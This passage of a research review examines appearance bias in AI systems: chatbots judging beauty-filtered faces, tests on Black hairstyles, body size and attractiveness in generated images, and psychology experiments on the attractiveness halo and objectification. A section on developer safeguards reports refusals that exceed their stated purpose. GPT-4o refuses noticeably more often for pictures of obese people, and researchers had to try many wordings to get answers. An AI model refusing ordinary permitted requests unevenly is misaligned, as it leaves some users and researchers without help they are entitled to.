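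The filter affected judgements of women more than judgements of men in all seven models. In five of them, answers about women and men also differed more when the faces were filtered. The results for age and race were less consistent, but the effect tended to be stronger for middle-aged people than for older people, and weaker for Asian and Black people than for other groups.

These comparisons don't adjust for how much the filter altered each group's faces. If it changed women's faces more than men's, a model that treated both alike would still show a stronger effect for women. A weaker effect for Black faces could likewise mean that the filter suits them less well, rather than that the models treat Black people more fairly. Gulati and colleagues also note that beauty filters can make people look younger and make faces from different racial groups look more alike. Part of the effect that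 the study attributes to attractiveness may therefore come from apparent age or race.

### When nobody asks about looks

A model forced to choose between "confident" and "insecure" can hardly avoid a stereotype. In *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) gave four models a more open-ended task, writing a 50-word story about the pictured person's typical day. They used 40 standardised photographs of Black and white women and men, and collected 50 stories per photograph from each model. The photographs show different real people, so this was not a counterfactual experiment.

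The researchers used a statistical method to sort the stories' vocabulary into topics, one of which was appearance. Appearance made up about 2 percentage points more of the stories about women than of those about men in Ovis1.6, and about 2 points less in Llama-3.2. GPT-4 Turbo and BLIP-3 showed no significant gender difference. In BLIP-3, appearance made up nearly 6 points more of the stories about Black people than of those about white people, but this was not true of the other models.

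The finding that image taggers describe women by their looks therefore doesn't necessarily apply to chatbots. Chatbots might still do this when asked other questions, since a story about someone's day gives a model little reason to mention hair, and 40 faces are a small sample.

All four models wrote stories about women that were more alike than their stories about men. The stories were also more alike for faces that survey participants had rated as more typical of their gender. A very feminine-looking woman might therefore get a more standard story than other women, even if the story never mentions her face.

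### Hair texture and style

There is less evidence on hair than on weight or attractiveness. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) compares descriptions of generated images that show different people in closely matched scenes. LLaVA used "curly", "dreadlock", "afro" and "braid" disproportionately for Black people, and "blonde" for white people. In Howard and colleagues' larger experiment, "dreadlocks" was characteristic of all five downloadable models' answers about Black men. BakLLaVA's characteristic words for Black women included "frizzy", which is closer to a criticism.

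Most of these words are probably accurate, because the image generator presumably drew different hair on Black and white people. But a list of words that distinguish two groups can't show whether a model mentions hair equally often across groups when everyone has some, which is the question the congressional portraits raised. Even if every description mentioned hair, the list would still include "afro" for one group and "blonde" for the other.

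A chatbot's description of someone's hair matters more if it affects what else the chatbot concludes about them. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested five models by having them choose an occupation for each pictured person from a fixed list and, in one version, explain their choice. The study describes a learned stereotype that links particular hairstyles and Black people with the music industry. But comparisons between racial groups can't separate the effect of the hairstyle from that of the face. That would require pictures of the same person with different hair.

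Janice Gassam Asare, a workplace equity strategist, ran an informal test in August 2025, according to BET's *When AI Meets Hair Bias*. She generated four pictures of a Black woman and four of a white woman, all in identical outfits, according to AfroTech's *Black Women May Lose Job Opportunities Over AI Bias in Hair*. The Black woman had straight hair, a large afro, a very short afro or braids, and the white woman had straight hair, a pixie cut, a bob or long curls.

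In *I Tested AI on Different Black Hairstyles*, Gassam Asare says she submitted the pictures to Clarifai and Amazon Rekognition and asked the chatbot Claude which looked most professional and most intelligent. According to TheHub.news' *This Spelman Researcher Is Teaching AI How to Actually Understand Black Hair*, all three systems rated the Black woman most professional with straight hair. AfroTech adds that in the two tagging services' results, the Black woman with braids was the only one not labelled intelligent. She also received a lower happiness score than with straight hair or an afro.

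This is the kind of judgement that the CROWN Acts forbid employers to act on, but the test is too small to establish a pattern. It used one picture for each style, so a slightly different smile or collar could have decided a result. The happiness score adds to the doubt, because braids may affect how the software scores a face, or the generator may have drawn a less cheerful face beneath them. Asking the chatbot which of four pictures looks most professional also forces a ranking it might not otherwise have made. A proper test would need hundreds of women, several pictures of each style and people to check that the faces matched.

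No published experiment appears to have tested chatbots released in 2026 by varying only hair or only body weight. The newest large benchmark, *Melange* (2026), tests 23 downloadable models on 126,400 generated pictures in seven categories of bias. When the models gave a biased answer, it was the stereotypical one about three-quarters of the time. That figure combines the categories, so it doesn't measure bias about weight or hair separately. An older benchmark, *VLBiasBench* (2024), has a separate appearance category. Phi-3-vision, one of the better models tested, had an accuracy of 73.0 per cent in that category, its lowest in any of the ten.

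### What developers test and refuse

The clearest example of an unrequested remark about weight is in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which describes safety tests of the company's first widely released chatbot model that accepted pictures. Outside testers showed an early version a generated picture of a woman and asked it to advise her. They had not mentioned her weight, but the answer focused on body weight and body positivity. The card does not report how often the model gave such answers, so it is unclear how typical this one was.

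OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse requests for "ungrounded inferences", meaning conclusions that the picture and the user's text don't justify. Its examples include asking what job a woman has or what someone's personality type is. In the company's own tests, the released model refused all such requests.

Researchers outside OpenAI found the refusals less consistent. *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (2023) reports that the model refused four of 20 questions from a standard test of picture understanding, and the researchers could not work out why it refused some questions about people but answered others. Howard and colleagues later found that GPT-4o usually answered when asked for five keywords about a person's characteristics. It refused for 4.0 per cent of the pictures of obese men and 5.9 per cent of those of obese women, compared with between 0.6 and 1.5 per cent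 for the other groups. These figures show that a request for someone's characteristics could still get an answer. They don't contradict OpenAI's figures, because they come from a newer model and a vaguer question.

Howard and colleagues suspect that a filter was blocking offensive answers about obese people, but they could not check this. If so, GPT-4o's toxicity scores are low partly because the filter withheld offensive answers. The refusals also make the service unequal, because a user with a picture of a heavy person is more likely to get no help.

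Refusals also make the most widely used chatbots harder to study. Lee and colleagues tried more than 50 wordings before finding one that all four of their models would answer. Gulati and colleagues left out GPT-4 mainly because the licences for their photographs forbid uploading them to such services, but also noted that it often refuses to discuss a single face. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small downloadable models, which may have weaker safeguards than the chatbots most people use.

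OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists attractiveness, eye colour and intelligence among the ungrounded inferences that the model should refuse to make. This rule applies to recordings of people's voices, from which nobody could determine eye colour. Eye colour is visible in a photograph, but it is much less clear whether a judgement of attractiveness can be "grounded" in one, and the rule does not settle that question.

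A ban on all remarks about appearance would make chatbots less useful to blind people and people with low vision. Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI worked with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for these users. The testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of the faces and visible features of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. OpenAI agreed to develop a way for the Be My Eyes product to describe people without identifying them by name. These users may want details such as "brown hair" or "heavy build", which sighted people can see for themselves.

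## Body size and attractiveness in generated images

An image generator has to give every person it draws a body, so researchers can use it to find out which bodies it associates with a word. If prompts that don't mention weight often produce heavy people for "lazy" and never for "diligent," the generator has linked those words to body size.

A generator and a tagger are different systems, so an association in one may be missing from the other. But they are trained on similar collections of captioned web images, and some share components. Stable Diffusion, for instance, uses the text encoder of a CLIP model to turn prompts into embeddings.

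### Moral words and body weight in DALL-E 3

*Decoding Fatphobia* (Warren, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) tested DALL-E 3, a 2023 image generator that OpenAI has since followed with newer models. The researchers chose 20 pairs of opposite moral terms, such as "lazy" and "diligent", based on stereotypes described by scholars of weight stigma. They generated 100 images for each term with the prompt "photo of a person who is [term]", 4,000 in all. Four of the researchers then rated the weight of everyone pictured against a row of drawn bodies, from 1 (extremely thin) to 10 (extremely fat). Ratings of 6 or 7 counted as overweight and 8 to 10 as obese.

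The people generated from negative terms had an average rating of 3.80 on a ten-point scale, and those from positive terms 3.26. Both averages are in the normal range, and the gap is small. But about 7 per cent of the people generated from negative terms were overweight or obese, compared with none of the 2,023 generated from positive terms.

That zero depends partly on the cut-off. The heaviest "good" person and the heaviest "strong-willed" person each had an average rating of 5.75, so at least one of the four raters must have considered each of them overweight.

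Body size can strongly predict a label even when most people given that label have ordinary bodies. In DALL-E 3's pictures, only 18 of the 100 "lazy" people were heavy, but none of the "diligent" people were. Guessing "lazy" for every heavy person in these 200 or so pictures would therefore always be right, and a model trained to label such pictures could learn the same rule.

Much of the average gap comes from a few word pairs. "Gluttonous" describes overeating, so drawing a fat person is close to a literal reading of the prompt. Without "gluttonous" and its opposite, "moderate", the gap falls from 0.54 to about 0.40. Removing the three pairs with the next largest gaps ("immoderate" and "austere", "greedy" and "charitable", "lazy" and "diligent") brings it below 0.2. DALL-E 3 therefore links heaviness mainly with excess and idleness, and much less with bad character in general.

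In 14 of the 20 pairs, the negative term produced significantly heavier people. Four pairs showed no significant difference, including "disgusting" and "clean", where one might expect a large difference. In the other two, the negative term produced thinner people. "Poor" produced the thinnest people of all 40 terms, averaging 2.47, although Warren and colleagues point out that poverty in the United States now often goes with higher weight.

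Averages can also hide a stereotype. DALL-E 3's "unhealthy" and "healthy" people had similar average ratings, 3.38 and 3.22, but 54 per cent of the unhealthy people were underweight and 14 per cent were overweight or obese. These two groups largely cancelled each other out in the average.

Two of the paper's tables give different values for some averages. "Lazy" averages 4.58 in one and 4.85 in the other, "austere" averages 3.20 and 3.02, and the overall gap is 0.54 or 0.57. The differences listed for the two affected pairs match the first figures, so the second figures are probably typing errors. The errors are too small to affect the conclusions.

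A more serious complication is that DALL-E 3 uses a language model to expand short prompts before drawing. If the language model added "an overweight man on a sofa" to a request for a lazy person, some of the stereotype would come from the language model rather than the image model.

The study's strongest finding is that heavy people were underrepresented overall. Among the people in the images, 3.4 per cent were overweight or obese and about 24 per cent were underweight, compared with about 73 per cent and 1.6 per cent of American adults. OpenAI's users don't all live in the United States, but a lower benchmark for overweight and obesity would still leave a wide gap.

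### Body size in other generators

*Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence* (Wiegand, Jung and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shortage in four commercial generators: Adobe Firefly, Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney. The researchers generated 9,060 pictures of patients, covering 29 diseases, and two raters judged each patient's weight. Between 3 and 5 per cent of the patients were overweight, depending on the generator, compared with 32 per cent of the general population in the study's reference figures.

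Obesity was one of the 29 diseases, and its pictures make up about 3.4 per cent of each generator's set. Most of the heavy patients may therefore have come from the obesity prompt. The raters agreed well with each other, but many pictures did not show the whole body, and Wiegand and colleagues warn that weight is hard to judge from a face.

The images showed no consistent pattern by gender or race. In the pictures of stigmatised diseases, Bing and Meta showed women as heavier than men, and people of other races as heavier than white people. Midjourney showed the opposite in both cases.

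Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, coded body type in pictures from two downloadable generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1. In Stable Diffusion's pictures, 29 per cent of people generated from negative attributes were overweight, compared with 7 per cent for positive attributes. The figures were 22 per cent for negative actions and 1 per cent for positive ones, and 26 per cent for both negative and positive emotions.

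These figures weakly support Warren and colleagues' result. The positive attributes included "fit", which describes a body type, and the paper gives no measure of how well the raters agreed. Flux-1 also generated more underweight people for negative attributes than for positive ones (40 per cent compared with 20), much as DALL-E 3 did for "unhealthy".

Developers can change the mix of bodies in generated images, but the measured change depends on which model labels the pictures. *EquiSteer* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a generator's internal calculations so that it draws slim, average and heavy people more evenly in each profession. For pictures from the generator SDXL, the measured imbalance fell by 31 per cent when CLIP labelled them and by 62 per cent when GPT-4o did. *EquiSteer* reports that GPT-4o's labels agreed well with people's, so CLIP probably understated the improvement.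 An even split is only one possible target, since real professions may not have equal numbers of slim, average and heavy people.

### Measuring how close "trustworthy" faces are to "attractive" ones

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* tests whether image generators draw people with good qualities as good-looking, which would resemble the attractiveness halo in people. The researchers generated 26,400 faces, half with Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) and half with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2024). A typical prompt was "Front photo of a trustworthy Black woman". The prompts covered women and men of three races and described them as attractive, happy, intelligent, sociable or trustworthy, as the opposite of one of these, or with no such word. There were 200 faces for each combination of model, gender, race and description, cropped to remove clothes and background.

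Nobody rated the faces for attractiveness. The "attractive" and "unattractive" faces served as reference points, and the researchers measured which of them the other faces resembled more. They computed an embedding for each face, then the distances between embeddings. For a set of faces such as "trustworthy Black women", the score is:

*L* = average distance to the "unattractive" faces − average distance to the "attractive" faces

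With *e*ᵢ for the embeddings of the faces in the set, *u*ⱼ for the unattractive faces and *a*ⱼ for the attractive ones, this is:

*L* = meanᵢⱼ |*e*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ| − meanᵢⱼ |*e*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ|

Suppose a trustworthy face is 0.9 and 0.7 away from two unattractive faces, and 0.8 and 0.6 away from two attractive ones. The average distances are 0.8 and 0.7, so *L* = 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. A positive score means the face is closer on average to the attractive faces. In the study, each average covers 200 × 200 = 40,000 distances.

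Faces generated from positive words had positive scores and those from negative words had negative scores, in both generators and for women and men of all three races. The researchers found the same pattern with embeddings from ArcFace, a face-recognition network. All but one of the differences were statistically significant, but significance is easy to reach with 40,000 distances from only 200 faces.

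A second measure uses correlations between embeddings instead of distances. It takes the attractive faces' average correlation with faces generated from positive words, then subtracts their average correlation with faces generated from negative words. In the older generator, measured with CLIP, the link between looks and good qualities was strongest for Asian women (0.084) and weakest for white women (0.013). In the newer one, the three groups of women were much closer together, at 0.051 to 0.061. Women scored higher than men on average, but white men had that generator's highest score, 0.065.

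When the prompt contained no descriptive word, CLIP embeddings showed that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew women's faces, but not men's, closer to its attractive faces than to its unattractive ones. This lean was mostly new, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 had mostly drawn faces closer to its unattractive ones. The difference between women and men was less sharp with ArcFace. On the correlation measure, women's faces leaned towards attractive by 0.049 to 0.073, and white and Black men's faces leaned slightly the same way, by 0.014 and 0.012, while Asian men's faces did not.

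The distance measure can overstate attractiveness, especially for these neutral faces. If a generator's unattractive faces vary more than its attractive ones, they will be farther on average from almost any face, and *L* will rise even if the face is no more attractive. Comparing "trustworthy" with "untrustworthy" faces largely avoids this problem because both scores use the same reference faces, but neutral faces have no opposite to compare them with.

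In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) had earlier analysed 13,200 faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 using the distance between group averages, a measure less sensitive to this kind of spread. They found a clear link between attractiveness and positive qualities for Asian and Black women. The results for white women and men were inconsistent, and white women's faces generated from positive words were sometimes closer to the average for unattractive faces. The finding for white faces in the older generator therefore depends on the measure.

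The embeddings also can't show what makes two sets of faces similar. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, "unhappy" women look sad, but they also look older and less groomed, and wear no makeup. A "happy" face might be close to an "attractive" one because both are young and smiling. That would still reflect a stereotype about how happy people look, but the stereotype would be partly about age.

### Women's faces that software misclassifies

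*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* also reports how well three widely used programs recognised the gender named in the prompt. These are the percentages of Stable Diffusion 3.5's faces that they classified correctly:

| Program | Men, neutral | Women, neutral | Women, "unhappy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | 89.8 | 83.0 | 12.3 |
| DeepFace | 100 | 76.5 | 9.7 |
| FairFace | 100 | 99.8 | at least 88.7 |

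InsightFace also recognised only 49.2 per cent of the "unattractive" women as women, and only 10.0 per cent of the "unattractive" Black women. The recognition rate for men's faces did not drop comparably with negative words.

The images may account for some of the programs' errors. An answer counted as correct if it matched the gender named in the prompt, and nobody checked whether people would see the pictured face as a woman's. Stable Diffusion may have drawn some "unhappy women" who look like men. But FairFace still classified nearly nine in ten or more correctly, so most of the faces must contain enough information to identify the gender named in the prompt.

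Doh and colleagues suggest makeup as one explanation. Earlier research found that gender classifiers rely heavily on cosmetics around women's eyes and lips, and the faces generated from negative words often show no makeup. If so, software could be more likely to fail to recognize a woman as a woman when she doesn't meet a beauty standard. Testing classifiers on photographs of the same real women with and without makeup would provide better evidence.

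The paper's exact percentages may also be unreliable. For the older generator, its figures by race for InsightFace and neutral women average about 62 per cent, but its overall figure is 80.9 per cent.

### Generators released in 2026

DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 are now old. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest current evidence, from tests of 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. The prompts named a race or nationality, a sex and an occupation, or left one of these out, and never mentioned looks. The researchers scored 51,300 generated faces with three automatic measures of attractiveness, and 550 American adults rated a sample of generated and photographed faces from 1 to 7.

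The photographs had an average rating of 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored higher. These are the results for the six released in 2026, with the automatic scores given as effect sizes:

| Generator | Human rating | Difference from photographs | Average automatic difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 4.91 | +1.81 | +0.65 |
| Midjourney v8 | 4.72 | +1.62 | +0.36 |
| Grok Imagine | 4.62 | +1.53 | +0.43 |
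| FLUX.2-klein 9B | 4.18 | +1.08 | +0.34 |
| FLUX.2-klein 4B | 4.14 | +1.05 | +0.34 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.71 | +0.62 | −0.01 |

In human ratings, Midjourney's attractiveness advantage over photographs grew from 0.97 points in version 6 to 1.62 in version 8, but automatic measures showed it shrinking. Alvero and colleagues suggest that measures trained on real photographs may miss what people find appealing in newer generated faces.

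The size of the gap also depends on which photographs the generated faces are compared with. On one automatic measure, generated faces scored 1.98 standard deviations above the plain portraits of the Chicago Face Database and similar collections, but only 0.06 above MEBeauty, a collection made for research on facial beauty. The generators clearly draw people who look better than those in plain portraits, but it is less certain how they compare with the pictures people choose to post of themselves.

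Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian faces also had the three lowest average scores on all three automatic measures. The researchers' main measure was trained only on Chinese observers' ratings of Asian and white faces, so it could be biased against Black faces. However, on its five-point scale, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 points in photographs and 0.61 in generated pictures. A constant bias would affect both gaps equally, so it can't explain the increase.

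Body size doesn't seem to explain the racial gap either. Adjusting for the apparent fullness of the face, along with age, skin lightness and about 40 other features, left 77 per cent of the white–Black gap on this measure and 99 per cent on another. The study did not report how often each generator draws heavy people, and no published test appears to have coded body size in images from the generators released in 2026.

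Generated faces may also affect how people judge real ones. In an experiment with 570 American adults, participants who had seen eight very attractive generated faces chose 72.5 per cent of a set of job candidates for interview, while those who had seen ordinary photographs chose 77.4 per cent of the same set. The researchers chose generated faces with high attractiveness ratings, so typical output may have less effect.

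### Filtering training pictures by beauty

The good looks may be partly due to how developers select training pictures. Collections from the web contain many blurred, cluttered or badly lit images, so developers often use a program to predict how highly people would rate each picture's appearance, then discard those below a threshold. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on pictures filtered this way. Stability AI has not released the training data for version 3.5, but its documentation describes ranking images by aesthetics and filtering out sexual content and near-duplicates.

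*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program widely used to filter out bad photographs, and concludes that its scores reflect "imperial, realist, and male aesthetic sensibilities". If a predictor gives lower scores to pictures of heavy or plain people, the generator will be trained on fewer of those pictures.

No experiment described here directly tests the effect of filtering. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 differ in design, captions and data as well as filtering, so comparing them can't isolate the filter's effect. Tuning a finished generator with reward models, which favour attractive faces, could have the same effect. A proper test would train two otherwise identical generators, one on filtered and one on unfiltered pictures, and compare the people in their images.

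If filtering had removed certain features completely, generators could not draw them on request. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. The prompts described people with features that GPT-4 had classed as positive, neutral or negative; "frizzy hair" was classed as negative. Sixty women and non-binary people in Britain then rated 1,200 of the pictures.

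The raters judged that 86.5 per cent of the pictured people had lighter skin and 74 per cent were in a younger age group. But their ratings showed no significant overall difference in how well the pictures matched positive, neutral and negative descriptions. These generators can apparently draw an unfashionable feature about as well as a fashionable one when a user names it. The narrow range of people they otherwise draw seems to result mostly from their defaults. Newer commercial systems also have such defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 overwhelmingly drew white, light-skinned people when the prompt did not specify race.

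## Laboratory experiments on how people judge appearance

Chatbots rate filtered faces as having better character, and image generators make "trustworthy" people look more like "attractive" ones. Psychologists found a similar tendency in people half a century ago, and many of the arguments that appearance labels do harm rely on their work. Most of the experiments compare people's reactions to different photographs. Others keep the person the same and change how they are described, or tell participants what to pay attention to, which is closer to what a label does.

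### The attractiveness halo

In the classic study *What Is Beautiful Is Good*, Dion, Berscheid and Walster (1972) showed 30 men and 30 women photographs of people whom others had already rated as attractive, average or unattractive. Judging from the photographs alone, participants thought the attractive people had more desirable personalities and expected them to do better in most areas of adult life, including work and personal happiness. Dion (1990), in *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness*, attributes the experiment's influence partly to the conflict between its result and people's ideals, since most people, if asked, would probably have said that you can't judge someone by their looks.

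Across later experiments, attractive people receive average ratings about half a standard deviation higher than less attractive people. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen attractive person would be rated higher than a randomly chosen less attractive person about 64 times in 100.

The size of the halo depends on the trait being judged. *What Is Beautiful Is Good, But…* (Eagly, Ashmore and colleagues, 1991) combined experiments in which people judged strangers from photographs. Attractiveness raised ratings of social competence the most, ratings of intellectual competence moderately, and ratings of integrity and concern for others hardly at all.

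*Maxims or Myths of Beauty?* (Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues, 2000) reports 11 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They found that people judge attractive children and adults more favourably and treat them better, including those they already know. Raters also agreed about who was attractive, both within and across cultures.

Langlois and colleagues also found that attractive people behaved somewhat better and had more positive traits, so some of the credit they receive might be deserved. The evidence on intelligence is weak, though. One earlier meta-analysis found a correlation of only 0.04 between looks and intelligence in adults. Another found a difference of 0.24 standard deviations in adults, which fell to 0.02 without certain studies, and a difference of 0.41 in children.

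Any real difference in traits between attractive and unattractive people could also result from the halo effect. According to social expectancy theory, adults expect more of attractive children and treat them accordingly, and the children then develop the confidence and skills that the adults expected. In evolutionary theories, attractiveness is instead a sign of health that people evolved to notice. Both explanations could be true, and finding that attractive people have better traits doesn't show which one accounts for the difference.

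Comparing ratings of the same person with and without an improvement in looks rules out differences in real character as an explanation. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues made this comparison in *What is beautiful is still good* (2024), using the 462 faces and the beauty filter that were later used to test chatbots. Each of 2,748 participants rated ten pictures on seven-point scales. No participant saw the same person twice or was told that half the pictures had been filtered.

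The filtered faces received higher ratings for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness. To find out how closely each trait followed looks, the researchers fitted a straight line:

trait rating = β₀ + β₁ × attractiveness rating + error

β₁ is how many points the trait rating rises for each extra point of attractiveness. The last column of the table shows how much the average rating rose, calculated from these lines, when the filter raised average attractiveness from 3.57 to 5.01. For intelligence, the lines give 3.18 + 0.30 × 3.57 ≈ 4.25 before the filter and 4.11 + 0.12 × 5.01 ≈ 4.71 after it.

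| Trait | β₁, original faces | β₁, filtered faces | Rise in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Sociability | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The order broadly agrees with Eagly and colleagues, with social qualities near the top and trustworthiness at the bottom. The filter may have contributed to the figure for happiness, because it reshapes the eyes and lips and so may have made some people look happier as well as better-looking.

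Among the filtered faces, attractiveness had much less effect on judgements of intelligence. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the halo effect saturates, so that above a certain level, greater attractiveness improves judgements only slightly. This would explain why some earlier experiments found no halo effect. One of them compared two models from *Cosmopolitan* with and without professional make-up, and both may have been above that level even without it.

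The researchers also suggest that beauty filters could reduce the bias, because they narrow the differences between people. That would work only if nearly everyone used one. Someone who didn't would compete against people whose filters had raised their intelligence ratings by almost half a point on average.

The halo effect appeared for faces of every ethnicity in the study, including when raters judged people of an ethnicity other than their own. Despite this effect, participants rated women as less intelligent than men while rating them as more attractive, and the intelligence gap was wider with the filter. Gulati and colleagues also report that male raters considered women less intelligent with the filter than without it. This result is doubtful because the analysis rescaled the two sets of ratings separately, and the researchers themselves warn against comparing them directly.

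### Objectification and attention to a woman's looks

Objectification theory, which Fredrickson and Roberts proposed in 1997, suggests that a label such as "attractive" can harm a woman as well as help her through the halo effect. They argue that others objectify a woman when they treat her body as if it could represent her as a person. The theory deals mostly with the effects on women themselves. A woman who is often treated this way may begin to view her own body as an outside observer would, which psychologists call self-objectification. *My Physical Appearance at the Center of Others' Concerns* cites studies in which other people's focus on women's looks led to body shame and poorer performance on mental tasks.

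Heflick and Goldenberg (2009), in *Objectifying Sarah Palin*, studied how focusing on a woman's appearance affects the way others see her. About four weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, they recruited 133 students at the University of South Florida, 37 of them men. Each student wrote about either Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president, or the actress Angelina Jolie. Half were told to write their thoughts and feelings about "this person's appearance". The other half received the same instructions, but with only the words "this person".

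The students then rated how competent, intelligent and capable the woman was, from 1 to 7. Those who had written about her appearance gave an average rating of 4.4, compared with 4.9 for the others. The effect size is roughly 0.37 (0.5 / 1.35). The paper reports that the instruction accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in competence ratings, but its test statistic implies about 4 per cent.

The students' attention had changed, but they had received no new information about either woman. Those who focused on appearance wrote slightly more positive comments, and the analysis adjusted for tone, so negative remarks don't explain the drop.

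The researchers also measured how human the woman seemed. The students rated how well each of 25 traits described her, and then how essential each trait was to human nature. For each student, the researchers computed the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which is high when the traits that fit the woman are also the ones the student considers most human. After a standard statistical transformation, the correlation averaged 0.25 for students who had written about appearance and 0.43 for the others.

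The result for voting is much weaker. Among the students who rated Palin, the instruction to focus on appearance did not significantly reduce the intention to vote for her ticket. The researchers found a significant link only when they instead used how much each student had written about her looks, and students who already disliked her may have chosen to write more about them. Heflick and Goldenberg later argued in *Sarah Palin, a Nation Object (ifie)s* that the attention to her looks probably did hurt the Republicans. The experiment can't establish that, and the argument drew published criticism.

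The 2009 experiment included two women, both famous and good-looking, and no men for comparison. Heflick, Goldenberg and colleagues addressed these limitations in three studies, reported in *From Women to Objects* (2011). When participants focused on appearance, they rated women as less warm and moral in all three studies and as less competent in two. Their ratings of men did not fall. The pattern held for women who differed in race, attractiveness and occupational status.

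Ratings dropped for women but not for men. This helps to rule out the explanation that people gave lower ratings only because writing about a person's clothes left them with fewer of that person's achievements in mind, which should have lowered ratings of men too.

Replications in the wider field have had mixed results. FORRT's *Objects Don't Object*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a failed 2020 attempt to repeat a well-known finding that self-objectification makes women less politically active. Another entry, *More than a body*, lists a successful 2021 replication of work on how objectification changes the kind of mind people attribute to someone. That work is closer to the Palin experiment, but neither entry concerns how focusing on someone's appearance affects ratings of their competence.

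Both theories apply to make-up, since it makes faces more attractive and also draws attention to them. Bernard et al. (2020) found that people rated women's faces with make-up as less competent, warm and moral than faces without it, for both models and ordinary women. This is the reverse of the beauty-filter result, possibly because participants could see the make-up but didn't know about the filter. If so, the lower ratings may be a response to visible effort to look good rather than to good looks themselves.

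### News stories that describe a candidate's looks

Telling people to write about someone's appearance is a heavy-handed way to direct their attention. A passing description in a news story is more like a label. Two research teams tested such descriptions in 2013 and got conflicting results.

Name It. Change It., a project of two American women's organisations, commissioned the first test. In *An Examination of the Impact of Media Coverage of Women Candidates' Appearance*, Lake, Snell and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,500 likely voters online about an invented congressional race between Jane Smith and Dan Jones. After voters read short profiles of the candidates, 49 per cent supported Smith and 48 per cent supported Jones.

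The voters then received a news story about each candidate's support for an education bill. The Jones story did not mention his looks. The Smith story came in four versions, each given to a quarter of the sample. The neutral version mentioned her "brown blouse, black skirt, and modest pumps". The positive version called her "fit and attractive" and fashionably dressed. The negative version criticised her heavy make-up and "fake, tacky nails".

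| Description of Smith's looks | Vote for Smith | Vote for Jones | Favourable view of Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 69% |
| Neutral | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Positive | 43% | 54% | 57% |
| Negative | 42% | 55% | 58% |

The positive description hurt Smith almost as much as the negative one. The neutral description is the most relevant to image taggers, because a tagger could easily output "brown blouse" or "black skirt". Its effect on the vote is uncertain, because Smith's vote fell by only 4 points. With about 375 people in each quarter of the sample, two quarters could differ by about 7 points by chance. The 8-point drop in favourable views is harder to attribute to chance.

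The neutral description reduced Smith's support only among men, from 49 per cent with no description to 38 per cent. Among women, support rose from 50 to 53 per cent. Each of these figures is based on only about half as many people as those in the table, so the difference between men and women could easily change in a new sample.

Lake and colleagues conclude that the male opponent, Jones, "paid no price for this type of coverage". But nobody described Jones's looks, so the survey could not have shown whether such coverage would hurt him. Voters might think as poorly of a man as of a woman when a story about education describes the candidate's clothes.

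The second test did include men. *Who Cares What They Wear?* (Hayes, Lawless and Baitinger, 2014) reports an experiment in which 961 adults each read one of eight versions of an article about an education bill. The candidate was either Susan Williams or Michael Stevenson, in a navy blue suit with a red scarf or tie. The versions described the clothes neutrally, as "fit and stylish", as "disheveled and sloppy" or not at all. HuffPost's *Female Politicians' Clothing* quotes the wording.

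The negative description made the candidate seem less professional, and Hayes and colleagues report that it hurt the woman and the man equally. Neutral and positive descriptions had no effect on either.

In a published reply, Name It. Change It. (2013) pointed out that its descriptions came from real press coverage of women, whereas its critics appeared to have made theirs up. It also objected that the critics had announced their results before releasing the study. The difference in descriptions could matter, because "fit and attractive" judges a woman's body, while "fit and stylish in a classic navy blue suit" mostly judges an outfit. Readers of a story about schools may resent the first and ignore the second.

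The second experiment is the better test of whether the penalty is larger for women than for men, but it is imprecise. Each article had about 120 readers. The extra penalty for women is a difference between two differences, so estimating it takes four of these groups. Its standard error is about √(4/120) ≈ 0.18 standard deviations, so an extra penalty as large as the effect in the Palin experiment would have had about an even chance of reaching significance. The result rules out a very large extra penalty for women, but not a moderate one.

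How often the press describes the appearance of each sex is a separate question from how much harm each mention does. Name It. Change It. maintains that coverage of male politicians rarely mentions their hair, clothes or figure, but Hayes, Lawless and Kurtz (2020) write that the news media tend to cover male and female candidates similarly. Even if each mention does the same harm to everyone, women suffer three times the harm if they receive three times as many mentions. Audits of image taggers found a similar imbalance in labels.

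That argument fails if a single mention does no harm. Hayes and colleagues detected no effect from neutral mentions, and many harmless mentions may still be harmless. Labels such as "black hair" are neutral, so whether a surplus of them could hurt women depends largely on the effect of neutral mentions. The two experiments gave different results for that effect, and neither provides strong evidence.

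### Black women's natural hair

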